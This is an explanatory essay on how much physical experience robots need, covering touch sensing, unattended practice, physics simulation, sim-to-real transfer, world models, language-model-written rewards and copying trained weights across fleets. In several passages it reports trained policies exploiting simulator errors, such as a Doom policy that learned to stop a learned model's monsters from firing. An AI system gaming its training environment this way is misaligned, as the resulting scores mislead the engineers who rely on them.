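Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record them and which parts of the signal mattered. There is no comparable way to store and replay touch. If he is right, the missing experience can't be measured in years of existing recordings, because those recordings leave out the touch information a robot has to learn from.

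The match experiment doesn't quite establish that. The woman eventually lit the match, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. QT-Opt reached 96 percent with a single camera and a two-fingered gripper, and it learned to detect from the images alone that an object was slipping. Touch seems much more important for small parts and fine adjustments, and the pin task involves both. A wrist force sensor may be enough for a pin that the gripper already holds firmly, but probably not for handling a match. Brooks mentions work at MIT in which a person wears a robot hand beside their own and records touch together with movement, so better equipment may be able to close the gap he describes.

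### What robots learn from their own attempts

Letting robots practise unattended would be the least laborious way to get more experience. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, tested a simple version. They trained a policy on human demonstrations, let the robot try the task alone, and then trained a new policy on the demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts. They did this for seven tasks, two on real robots and five simulated, and collected over 100 hours of data.

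When a robot trained on its own successful attempts, its performance improved by around 10 percent and then usually levelled off, though in some cases it got worse. A few extra human demonstrations generally helped more than even ten times as much data from the robot. This makes sense because a robot that keeps only its successes mostly collects more examples of what it can already do. An arm that inserts pins, for example, would record many easy insertions and learn nothing about jammed pins. Human demonstrations from starting positions where the robot had failed improved the policy more than the same number from random positions.

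Unattended practice also required a lot of human work. Mirchandani and colleagues first tried folding socks, but even after they had labelled 700 attempts by hand, their automatic check misjudged 10 to 20 percent of results. They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. About once in a hundred attempts the mitt got stuck or fell out of reach, so they tied a string to it. Then the success rate of an unchanged policy fell over several hundred attempts, apparently because the mitt was losing its shape, and recovered after the mitt was left unused for a few hours. They eventually switched to rigid objects. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a review, a larger operation may just collect more repetitive or mislabelled data if such resets and checks are unreliable.

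These results don't rule out robots teaching themselves, because each policy learned a single task from scratch, without the large-scale pretraining that newer systems use. Mirchandani and colleagues tried methods that also learn from failures, but with at most a few hundred successful attempts per task, whereas QT-Opt had 580,000 attempts. HIL-SERL and RECAP also start from better networks and use human corrections. That helps explain their larger gains, but the corrections take some of a person's time for each hour of practice.

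Even a skill that takes two hours to learn can take much longer to verify. After 100 successes in 100 trials, a failure rate of up to about 3 percent is still plausible at 95 percent confidence. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, the memory-module robot would need about 30,000 successes in a row, which would take 40 hours at 4.8 seconds each, not counting resets. Factories often need that level of reliability, and it is hard to reach. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages, about 500 for each hour of data, and according to Goldberg they still drop a package a few times an hour.

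## What simulation can replace

A simulator removes most of the chores that slow down real practice, such as fetching a dropped pin or waiting for a crumpled oven mitt to recover its shape. If robots could do all their practice in simulation, premise 2 would hardly matter for learning.

### Thousands of bodies on one chip

A physics simulator tracks the position and speed of every part of a robot and of the objects around it. Every few milliseconds of simulated time, it calculates the forces from motors, gravity and contact and updates the positions and speeds. A graphics chip can apply the same calculation to many sets of numbers at once, so it can simulate thousands of copies of the robot together. All the copies run the same policy. After a short stretch of movement, the training program pools their results, adjusts the policy's weights and resumes the simulation. When training ends, engineers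 load the weights onto the real robot, where readings from real sensors replace the simulated ones.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk in simulation. They simulated 4,096 copies on slopes, stairs and obstacles, and moved each copy to harder ground once it had crossed easier ground. Each copy took 24 steps between weight updates, at 50 steps per simulated second, and training ended after 1,500 updates. Each copy therefore gained 12 minutes of simulated experience, or 34 days across all copies, and the training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

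The conversion to years of experience per day is

years per day = N × r / 365

where N is the number of copies and r is the speed of each copy relative to real time. Here r is 12/20, or 0.6, so the card produced about 6.7 years of experience per day.

Here r is below 1, meaning that each simulated robot gathered experience more slowly than a real one would have, partly because the 20 minutes include the weight updates. In principle, 4,096 real ANYmals could have collected the same experience in 12 minutes, if people had been standing by to pick them up after every fall. The simulator let Rudin and colleagues do without several thousand robots and their handlers, but it didn't speed up each robot's movements.

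The 1,500 updates also had to run one after another. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of copies up to about 4,000, and more slowly beyond that. When the amount of data per update is fixed, adding copies shortens the stretch of data each one contributes, and the policy learned poorly from stretches much shorter than half a second. Simulated training therefore takes serial time too, although a faster computer can shorten it.

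OpenAI had used far more computing two years earlier. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for a five-fingered hand on about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. If "several" means four, that is more than 100 years of simulated experience per day.

Some companies now claim higher rates. NVIDIA's *Skild AI*, a promotional page about a robotics start-up that uses NVIDIA's software, claims "a millennium of experience within days". That amount is believable, since about 30 graphics cards could simulate a thousand years in five days at the rate Rudin and colleagues achieved. But NVIDIA sells the cards, and the number of simulated years is weak evidence of how well the robots work.

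### From the simulator to the real robot

The Rubik's cube hand shows how much performance can be lost between simulation and real hardware. A separate program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to turn them without dropping the cube. When Akkaya and colleagues tested it on a hard scramble that required 43 moves, their best policy completed the whole sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. These results depended on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

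Walking transferred better. The real ANYmal climbed up and down stairs, although Rudin and colleagues limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second because the height map it built from laser scans was poor.

By 2025, humanoids could learn to walk this way about as quickly. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on one graphics card. The simulated robots had to cope with rough ground and regular shoves. With four cards, the researchers also trained a G1 to copy recorded human movements, including a dance of more than two minutes. They showed the results on real robots mainly through videos, so it is unclear how often the robots fall.

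*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes robot policies trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real ones. The policies picked up and placed real objects and opened real doors in surroundings they had not encountered in training. These results challenge the view, which many roboticists have held, that robots can't learn to handle objects from simulation alone.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) compares simulated and real training data for a humanoid that walks and handles objects. Its developers reconstructed real scenes in a simulator and generated demonstrations there. Under matched conditions, the policy trained only on simulated data succeeded 20 percentage points more often than one trained on real data. Across five more varied settings, success rose from 23 to 69 percent without further real demonstrations. Varying a scene in a simulator takes far less effort than having a person demonstrate each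 variation, which probably explains much of the gain. But a 69 percent success rate is still far too low for factory use, and the method requires measurements of a real scene to start with.

### What simulators get wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the difference between a simulator and the world from the sim-to-real gap, which is the loss of performance that results. A simulator can be quite wrong without causing much loss if the policy tolerates its errors.

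Contact is one of the largest sources of error in simulation. When two real objects touch, their surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and the objects may stick and then slip. To save computing time, most simulators treat contact as a few points or as stiff springs. Rudin and colleagues simulated contact only for ANYmal's feet, shanks, knees and base, and used time steps of five milliseconds.

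Five-millisecond steps were good enough for walking, but they would be too coarse for the robot arm and its pin. In the earlier example, the force on the pin peaked 11 milliseconds after contact, so the simulator would calculate only two points before the peak. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would require 50 times as much calculation. If everything else stayed the same, one graphics card would then produce about seven weeks of experience per day, instead of the 6.7 years per day it produced for walking.

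Friction inside the robot matters as well. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on force-based grasping, lists play between gears, joints that stick before they start to move, and motors that respond late. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), engineers can often fix errors in a robot's geometry and calibration, but errors in friction, contact, deformation and delay are harder to eliminate. Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to predict the forces ANYmal's motors produce because the robot's springy joints were so hard to model. They took the approach from earlier researchers, who had fitted such a network to measurements of the real motors.

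Soft materials are even harder to simulate, because cloth can fold and touch itself in so many ways. In a simulator, thin fabric may pass through a gripper, and a real robot can't reproduce a movement that relied on this. *SimWeaver* (2026) describes a workaround that ignores contact between folds of cloth near the gripper's jaws, then makes the simulator untangle the folds before they leave that region. The paper reports no measured loss of performance on real robots from doing this. A simulator can therefore sometimes get a detail wrong on purpose, if the task doesn't depend on it.

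Simulated sensor data is often too clean. Real cameras distort images, and their noise varies with lighting, temperature and movement. Touch is especially hard to simulate. According to *Tactile Robotics* (2025), simulators that calculate a touch sensor's output from the shape of the contact still get force and friction wrong. Calibrating them against real grasps helps, but mainly when the contact is simple. This supports Brooks's point that touch is much harder to record and replay than images.

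Finally, a real machine's gears wear, its motors heat up and its batteries weaken, while the simulated machine stays new. Akkaya and colleagues reran an older OpenAI policy that turned a block in a robot hand to requested positions. It had originally averaged 18.8 turns in a row, but in the rerun it averaged only 4. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in both the hardware and the simulation since the original test, so wear may be only part of the explanation.

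### How small errors grow

A theorem called the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can move a policy's simulated score from its real score. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version of it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). If a simulator is nearly right about every step, the two scores are close, but the possible difference between them grows with the number of steps.

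In symbols, suppose that for every situation and every action, the simulated and real probabilities of any next outcome differ by at most ε. Let J be the probability that a policy π completes a task of H steps. Then

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

This is because one can pair a simulated attempt with a real one so that, if they have matched so far, they also match at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore match for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and their results can differ only if they diverge at some step. If the task awards up to one point per step instead of a single score at the end, the bound grows roughly as εH²/2, because an early divergence can affect the points earned at every later step.

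At 50 commands a second, a five-second insertion has 250 steps. With ε = 0.001, the real success rate could be up to 22 percentage points below the simulated one. For a two-minute task of 6,000 steps, the bound exceeds 99 points, so the simulated score gives almost no guarantee of real success. By the same arithmetic, a Rubik's cube hand that succeeds at 96 percent of its moves completes 43 in a row only about 17 percent of the time, close to the two in ten that OpenAI observed.

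The lemma gives a worst-case bound that is far too pessimistic for many robots. If a simulator predicts one exact position for the pin and is off by a thousandth of a millimetre, its prediction never exactly matches the real outcome. Then ε is 1 and the bound is useless, even though the error may not matter.

Tracking distances is often more informative. If each step adds an error δ and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after H steps is δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). With δ = 0.01 millimetres and 250 steps, the total is 2.5 millimetres if L is 1 and about 11 millimetres if L is 1.01. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1 millimetres.

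A policy that senses and corrects its mistakes can keep L below 1. This probably explains much of why walking transfers so well, since a robot that can recover from a shove can also recover from a slightly wrong estimate of friction. Contact can push L above 1. For example, when a pin catches on the rim of a hole, a tiny sideways difference may decide whether it slides in or jams.

Training can make a simulator's errors more harmful, because it searches for whatever scores well in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may score well by exploiting those errors. So the simulator must be accurate in the unusual situations that training finds, as well as those its designers thought to check.

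### Training on many wrong simulators

Domain randomization varies friction, mass, motor delay or camera images from one simulated robot to the next, and trains a policy to work across all of them. Engineers then don't have to find the one correct setting. They hope the real world falls within the range of simulated conditions.

Akkaya and colleagues found that randomizing the simulation made the vision system that estimated the cube's orientation much more accurate on real images. Without randomization, its average error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees in simulation but fell to 7.8 degrees on real images.

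In the same project, a policy trained for the block-turning task on ranges of variation chosen by hand did very well in simulation but badly on the robot. To address this, OpenAI used automatic domain randomization, which starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. The table gives the average number of successful turns in a row, with a maximum of 50.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
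|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, longer and with more computing | 46.7 | 32.0 |

A team that looked only at the simulated scores would have preferred the first policy, although the second did five times as well on the real hand. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend measuring how closely simulated and real scores correlate across policies. For the seven policies that OpenAI tested on the real hand, the correlation works out at about 0.69. With a correlation at that level, a team can use simulated scores to weed out poor policies, but not to choose reliably between good ones.

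Randomization also has drawbacks. Seo and colleagues note that wide variation makes learning harder and that, before their faster method, it had pushed humanoid training back to several hours. Engineers can also vary only what the simulator represents. Changing a friction coefficient won't help much if the real surface follows a different law of friction.

Joint training combines simulated data with a limited amount of real data. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues found in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) that adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by 38 percent on average. But in a 2025 study of robots pushing objects across a table, Adam Wei, Russ Tedrake and colleagues found that performance eventually levelled off as they added simulated data, and that more real data raised that level. Simulated data can therefore replace some real data, but not all of it.

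### Simulators learned from experience

Engineers can build a simulator without writing down the physics by training a network on recorded experience to predict what follows an action. Such a network, called a world model, can work even when nobody knows the right equations. Wu and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk in an hour, and it learned mainly from movements that its world model had predicted. In the same experiment, a robot trained with a standard method without a world model learned to roll over but not to stand or walk.

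World models now also help with handling objects. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), Yanjiang Guo and colleagues trained one on about 95,000 recordings from real robots. They let a policy practise inside it, and training the policy further on its successful attempts raised its success rate from 38.7 to 83.4 percent. The additional practice needed no robot time, but collecting the recordings had taken a lot of it.

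A learned simulator can be wrong in ways its designers didn't anticipate. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs. The policy survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model, but only 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than random play. It had learned movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy in a more random version of the model, it survived for fewer steps there (918) but more in the actual game (1,092).

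This is a video game from 2018, and current models are much better, but the problem remains. Aljalbout and colleagues list errors that build up in long predictions, poor performance in new environments and the need for a lot of data. A world model can also be least reliable in the situations a robot most needs to practice, since jammed pins and other failures are often rare in the recordings.

### Language models that write the reward

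Somebody also has to define what counts as good behaviour in the simulation. Rudin and colleagues used a reward with nine terms, which favoured moving at the commanded speed and penalised things such as collisions and jerky movement. Tuning a reward like this can take a specialist many training runs.

In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write several versions of the reward code. They trained a policy with each in simulation, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the best version. Across 29 simulated tasks, its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent, with an average improvement of 52 percent.

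The sequel, *DrEureka* (2024), also had the language model choose the ranges for domain randomization, and its developers tested the resulting policies on real robots. A robot dog trained this way walked 34 percent faster and 20 percent further than one trained with human-designed settings.

These systems matter for the argument about self-improvement because they speed up the design of training. As Luo and colleagues point out, both search in simulation, where they can test many candidates in parallel, whereas ENPIRE, a newer system whose coding agents learn from robot experiments, needs real trials during its search. But a language model that receives only simulated scores can't detect the simulator's errors. If the simulation has too much friction, the model will keep improving the reward for those incorrect conditions.

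### How much correction the simulator needs

The first real test usually reveals something the simulator missed. Engineers then adjust the simulation and train the policy again. Seo and colleagues give this cycle as their main reason for wanting fast training, and the recipe Aljalbout and colleagues recommend ends with the same step.

Suppose one such round takes two hours of tests on the robot and 12 hours of training, about as long as it took to train an earlier policy for walking on rough ground. Cutting the training to 15 minutes shortens the round from 14 hours to 2.25, which makes it 6.2 times as fast. Instant training would make it only 7 times as fast, because the real tests would still take two hours. The limit on how quickly a robot can learn a skill therefore depends on how many rounds of correction the skill requires.

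That number can be small when engineers know the right equations and lack only a few values. Even then, the choice of measurement matters. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block, where greater weight and greater friction can produce the same resistance. More pushes of the same kind may not tell the two apart, but weighing the block would. A clever experimenter can therefore save physical time in such cases, as Loosemore argued.

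If the equations are wrong, no choice of values will make the simulator right everywhere. A learned correction can help, but engineers need real data from the conditions in which the robot will work. When nobody yet understands a phenomenon, researchers can use a simulator to work out what a hypothesis implies, but not to establish that it is true. Premise 2 then applies again, as in Kelly's example of the simulated cell.

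Current evidence suggests that the correction is small for walking and for simple handling of rigid objects. The equations of rigid bodies are well known, and the robot can usually fix an error, such as a foot landing a centimetre off target, before it becomes serious. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions in races, although air is difficult to model. The correction is likely to be much larger for folding cloth, work that depends on fine touch, and fitting together parts with very little clearance.

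An arm could learn in simulation to find the hole, line up the pin and search around the rim, then practise the final push on real hardware. But with HIL-SERL, robots already learn comparable tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours of real practice. Building an accurate simulator of one hole could easily take longer than the practice it replaces. Simulation becomes more worthwhile if the arm has to handle thousands of different pins and holes.

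Simulation is a much weaker substitute for the final test, such as the 30,000 successes in a row that the memory-module robot would need. The simulation lemma can guarantee a failure rate below one in 10,000 over 250 steps only if the simulator's error per step is below four in ten million. Engineers would also need real measurements to confirm that the error is that small.

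## What copying trained weights saves, and what it does not

Once one arm can insert the pin, an engineer can copy the skill to a second arm by running the same weights, with the same program, on that arm's computer. A master toolmaker can explain and demonstrate a skill, but each apprentice still has to learn it through practice.

OpenVLA, a freely available robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements, has 7 billion weights (Jayaraj, 2026, *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*). At two bytes per weight, the file is 14 gigabytes, which a robot with a 100-megabit connection can download in about 19 minutes. Sending it to 10,000 robots means moving 140 terabytes, which would take 31 hours on a single 10-gigabit line and cost $7,000 at five cents a gigabyte.

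Suppose 10,000 people each train for a year. If wages, teaching and materials cost $40,000 per person, the training costs $400 million, more than 50,000 times as much as the download. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the first robot and of the 10,000 robot bodies and their onboard computers.

The saving in calendar time is much smaller. People can train side by side, so all 10,000 finish after one year. If the first robot also needed a year to learn the skill, its copies would be ready 31 hours after the people. Copying saves calendar time only from the second group onward, when another 10,000 robots can be ready after a 31-hour download instead of the year that new apprentices would need.

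### Mortal and immortal skills

Geoffrey Hinton regards copying as a fundamental advantage of digital machines over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he points out that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but that in return different machines can run exactly the same model. He calls such a model immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine.

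An analog computer could use far less power than a digital one by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does. But what it learned would work only on that hardware and would be lost with it, so Hinton calls this computation mortal. A younger analog machine could learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but he describes this as "slow and painful", like human education. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation, partly because copies of a digital model can pool what they learn.

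Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimated the time and money people spend because they cannot copy their minds. A child usually needs two to three decades before it can do productive work, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala also suggested that digital minds might share individual skills as self-contained modules, so that one could master a skill and the others could install it.

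Bostrom listed similar advantages in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. A new copy of a program starts with all the program's knowledge, whereas a newborn remembers nothing of what its parents learned. But he added that machines can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format, so two AI systems of different design could not just swap skills. The same problem applies to Sotala's modules, because a neural network usually doesn't keep a skill such as inserting pins in a separate block of weights that an engineer could copy into another network.

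Copying also makes it easy to replace an old skill. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral claims of such minds, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that a copy of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted mind. A company that finds a better way to insert pins could upgrade every robot arm it owns in a day or two, whereas getting 10,000 experienced workers to change their habits could take years.

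These authors were mostly thinking of minds that need only a computer. Sotala estimated, on assumptions he considered fairly conservative, that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked personal computers. A robot policy also needs a robot, so the number of robots limits how many copies can do physical work.

### "Train once, deploy many"

*Train once, deploy many*, an Epoch AI essay by Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), bases an argument about economic growth on copying. A developer can run many copies of a model after training it once, so it can afford to spend far more on that training than anyone could spend on educating one person. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while each running copy needs a few dozen.

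The argument uses two quantities, the computing T that goes into training a model and the computing I that goes into running it. It also makes two assumptions about the output f. First, twice as many copies produce twice as much, so f is proportional to I. Second, developers can trade one kind of computing for the other. A model trained with x times less computing can match the original if its users spend x^c times more on running it, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best:

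f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I × T^c). Since output is proportional to the second quantity, it follows that

f(T, I) ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though the estimate is very uncertain. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both T and I gets four times the output for twice the computing, because it runs twice as many copies and each unit of computing used to run them achieves twice as much. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Human workforces can get increasing returns from new inventions, and AI systems can also get them from copying.

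The essay concedes that the trade-off between training and running usually works only over a few orders of magnitude. The trade-off must also have a limit, since no amount of training would let a computer produce a word with less than about one operation. The increasing returns would therefore last for only a limited number of doublings.

The essay also models an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the new chips go into training or running AI. Growth in this economy keeps accelerating. But chips are the only equipment in the model, so doubling the computing is enough to double chip production at once. Real chip production also needs factories and machine tools, and each wafer spends weeks going through them. The model, which the essay calls a toy, leaves out physical processes, so we can't use it to judge whether they slow growth.

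For robots, the formula must include a third quantity, the number of bodies. Two arms can insert twice as many pins as one, so the first assumption holds as long as the number of bodies doubles along with the computing. Better training can also greatly increase each arm's output. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the weaker policy in the memory-module experiment made about 126 successful insertions an hour and the stronger one made 750, a sixfold gain from training alone.

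However, the stronger policy can't achieve another gain close to sixfold on the same arm, because it already succeeds nearly every time and the arm's mass and motors limit how much faster each insertion can get. For a single physical task, then, the benefit of more training levels off once the policy is good, and output grows only in proportion to the number of arms. Increasing returns are likely to last longer in work where better thinking keeps improving the results, such as redesigning the product so that it no longer needs the pin.

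### A million robots that can't tie a knot

If a robot can't tie a knot, a million exact copies of it can't either. Let D be the time the first learner takes to acquire a skill, and R the time each later learner needs. Without copying, the skill reaches everyone after D + R at the earliest. Copying trained weights replaces R with the time a download takes, but it doesn't shorten D.

For most human skills, R accounts for most of the delay. People have tied knots for many thousands of years, and every new sailor still has to practise them. For a skill that no robot has yet, all of the delay is in D. So copying is most valuable for spreading existing abilities, whereas the argument about self-improvement is mainly about new ones.

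A million bodies can shorten D if the policy occasionally succeeds by luck. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that initially succeeded in only 0.4 percent of its attempts at a set of long simulated tasks. According to the paper, the model could hardly have learned these tasks by practising them, because it almost never received a reward. But if a million copies with that success rate each made one attempt, about 4,000 would succeed, which may well be enough to learn from.

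Succeeding by luck quickly becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Suppose a knot takes ten moves and a robot has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of them right. It would tie the knot once in 10 billion attempts on average, so a million robots would need an average of 10,000 attempts each. At half a minute per attempt, that takes three and a half days. A twenty-move knot would take the same robots about 95 million years. The robots would also have to vary their movements at random, because identical policies starting from identical situations would repeat the same mistake.

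A better way to shorten D is to learn something easier first. The model in the paper practised on three other sets of tasks, and its success rate on the long tasks rose from 0.4 to 39 percent before it had trained on any long tasks. It then succeeded often enough to learn from practising them, and further training raised the rate to 53.2 percent. Copies could have sped up each stage, but the stages would still have had to happen in order, so some serial time remains.

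### The same weights in a different body

Two robots with identical weights can still behave differently. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion piece critical of Hinton, points out that even their calculations can differ slightly, because computers round numbers and schedule operations in different ways. For robot arms, this is usually a minor problem compared with physical differences between the arms themselves. If a sensor in the shoulder joint is off by a tenth of a degree, an arm with a reach of 80 centimetres puts its gripper 1.4 millimetres out of place. A pin held in the gripper then misses its hole, unless the policy can use vision or touch to correct the error.

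A robot's skill is partly what Hinton calls mortal, meaning tied to particular hardware. The weights are digital, but the body is analog, and practice on a real robot adapts the weights to that body's quirks. If an arm's gears are loose, its policy may learn to overshoot slightly to compensate. A copy of that policy will also overshoot on an arm with tight gears.

Deepak Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at the agricultural robotics company Four Growers, sees such problems even when the robot stays the same. At customers' sites, cameras shift, grippers become stiffer or softer, the fixtures that hold parts move, and dirt builds up over weeks. The policy may give the same commands as when the robot passed its acceptance test, but the task has changed slightly. Jayaraj also describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet on the mirrored turn to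 the left, because the legs loaded the body differently. This is one engineer's experience and doesn't measure how often copies fail, but it fits the earlier finding that a crumpled oven mitt spoiled an unchanged policy.

Copying a policy between robots of different designs is harder. A policy that outputs seven joint angles won't work on an arm with six joints. Engineers often solve this by having the policy output a target position for the hand and letting each robot's own controller calculate the joint angles. But the new hand also looks different on camera. *Cloak* (2026) identifies this change in appearance, more than the way the policy commands movement, as the main obstacle to using one policy with several hands and grippers. In one of its tests on an unfamiliar robot hand, a policy tested for comparison failed to grasp a block and moved the empty hand to the bowl anyway. Cloak avoids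 the problem by masking the hand in the policy's input images.

Training a policy on data from many kinds of robot can improve its performance. In 2023, Google DeepMind and a large group of universities pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in the *Open X-Embodiment* project. A policy trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than the methods each laboratory had developed for its own robots. The gains came mainly where a laboratory had little data of its own. The pool included data from the robots used in these tests, so the result showed that data from other kinds of robot is useful, but not that a policy can control a kind of robot missing from its training data.

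Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, tested how well a trained network could control robot bodies it had never controlled before. They generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying limb length, number of knees and joint range. They trained a separate walking policy for each robot in the training set, then trained a single network to imitate all of these policies, giving it sensor readings and a description of each robot's joints. As they trained on more bodies, the network's average reward on unfamiliar bodies rose from 18 to nearly 30. The gains levelled off at around 100 training bodies for robots with four or six legs, but continued for humanoids.

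The final network, trained on 817 bodies, also worked without further practice on two real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a Unitree H1 humanoid. When the researchers restricted the movement of one of the Go2's knees by 20 percent, it kept walking with a steady limp. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to adjust to a new body. But the network had to learn by imitating hundreds of separately trained policies, which took 160 graphics cards about five days to train. Ai and colleagues did the relearning in advance, in simulation, where it is easier. They also chose walking because it depends little on cameras, so their result does not test the obstacle that Cloak addresses.

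Skill at handling objects transfers less well to new robots, although results improved quickly in 2026. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports tests on ten robot bodies that were new to the policy. An existing model, unmodified, succeeded in 0.4 percent of attempts, and the new method succeeded in 43.3 percent. The new method's success rate was about 61 percent on two groups of tasks, but 15 and 18 percent on the other two. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports 80.2 percent success in simulation across five unfamiliar arms. Earlier methods designed for such transfer reached at most 33 percent, and general-purpose policies almost never succeeded. The paper's policy uses only the positions of objects relative to the gripper and the geometry of the task, which are the same for any arm, and receives no information about the robot's joints.

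On real robots, developers usually still train a copied policy further for the new machine. *LM-X* (2026) compares a new general policy with two others on seven tasks and four robots that were rare in, or absent from, the new policy's earlier training. After each policy was trained further on the same number of demonstrations, the new one succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials and the others in 50.7 and 36.4 percent. The new policy's result is much better than starting from nothing, but a factory could not use an arm that fails a quarter of the time.

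Adaptation reduces what copying saves, but usually not by much. Suppose each of the 10,000 robots needs an hour of supervised practice after the download. The practice totals 10,000 hours, or about five working years, compared with 10,000 years for the human trainees. If the robots practise at the same time, the delay is only an hour. When the robots share a design, engineers have to make the larger adjustment to that design only once, because they can copy the adapted weights too.

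Local practice also makes the robots' weights differ from one another. Installing a better version from the developer then overwrites what each robot learned about its own gears and cameras. Engineers can store those local adjustments separately, but adjustments made for the old weights may not work with the new ones.

### When every copy has the same fault

Copying spreads mistakes as efficiently as skills. Suppose training has a 1 percent chance of leaving a serious flaw, such as mistaking a shiny bolt for an empty hole. If 10,000 workers learn separately, about 100 of them will have the flaw, give or take 10 or 20. If 10,000 robots run the same weights, there is a 99 percent chance that none has it and a 1 percent chance that all do. The average is 100 in both cases, but copying creates a real risk that all 10,000 fail at once.

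Shared flaws also make it less useful for one robot to check another's work. If two people learn independently and each has a one in 100 chance of having the flaw, the chance that both have it is one in 10,000. A robot checking its copy's work will overlook the same bolt, so the chance stays at one in 100.

In December 2023, for example, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second one hit the same truck. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. The company began installing a correction nine days later and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. A download takes only a few minutes, so most of the month presumably went into finding, testing and cautiously releasing the correction. Retraining thousands of human drivers would still have taken much longer, and the rest of the fleet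 received the correction without having to hit a truck first.

A developer could limit the damage by training ten policies separately and giving each to 1,000 robots. This requires ten rounds of training instead of one, and it helps only if the policies have different flaws. Policies that learn from the same data will probably share many flaws.

Differences between bodies also offer some protection. Jayaraj notes that a fault on one production line often doesn't carry over to the next. But these differences can hide a flaw in the weights. If the flaw first causes trouble on an arm with a worn gripper, a technician may well replace the gripper and leave the same weights running on the other 9,999 arms.

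## Learning from many bodies at once

Robots that run the same weights can also gather experience for one another. In the ideal case, the time it takes to learn something is the total experience required divided by the number of robots. If robots need Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience, a million of them working around the clock would collect it in about 37 days.

The division is correct for hours of recording, but the robots' experiences are repetitive. A million arms that insert the same kind of pin make 120 million half-minute attempts in an hour, and the first few thousand attempts probably reveal most of what there is to learn about that pin.

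Some experience also can't fit into 37 days. At the end the fleet has 100,000 years of recordings, but no robot has worked for more than 37 days, so no recording shows how a gripper behaves after two years of wear. (Robots in both hemispheres could at least record summer and winter at the same time.)

Some trials also depend on the results of earlier ones, as with the jammed pin. *SOP* (2026), a paper on robot maker AgiBot's training system, suggests that it matters a lot which policy produced the data. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised a policy's success rate only from 57.6 to 61.2 percent, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1 to 80 percent. During that practice, people corrected the robots' mistakes and the robots kept receiving new weights. The people giving the demonstrations couldn't know which mistakes the policy would make. By the same reasoning, much of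 what a million robots recorded in the first week would be out of date by the fifth week.

So the time a large fleet saves depends on how often it has to stop, learn from its results and continue with new weights.

### How many trials one update can use

A training program uses a batch of trials to estimate the direction in which to adjust the weights. The estimate is noisy when there are few trials, and averaging over more of them improves it. Once the estimate is good, further trials barely improve it, and the program has to adjust the weights before it can estimate the next direction.

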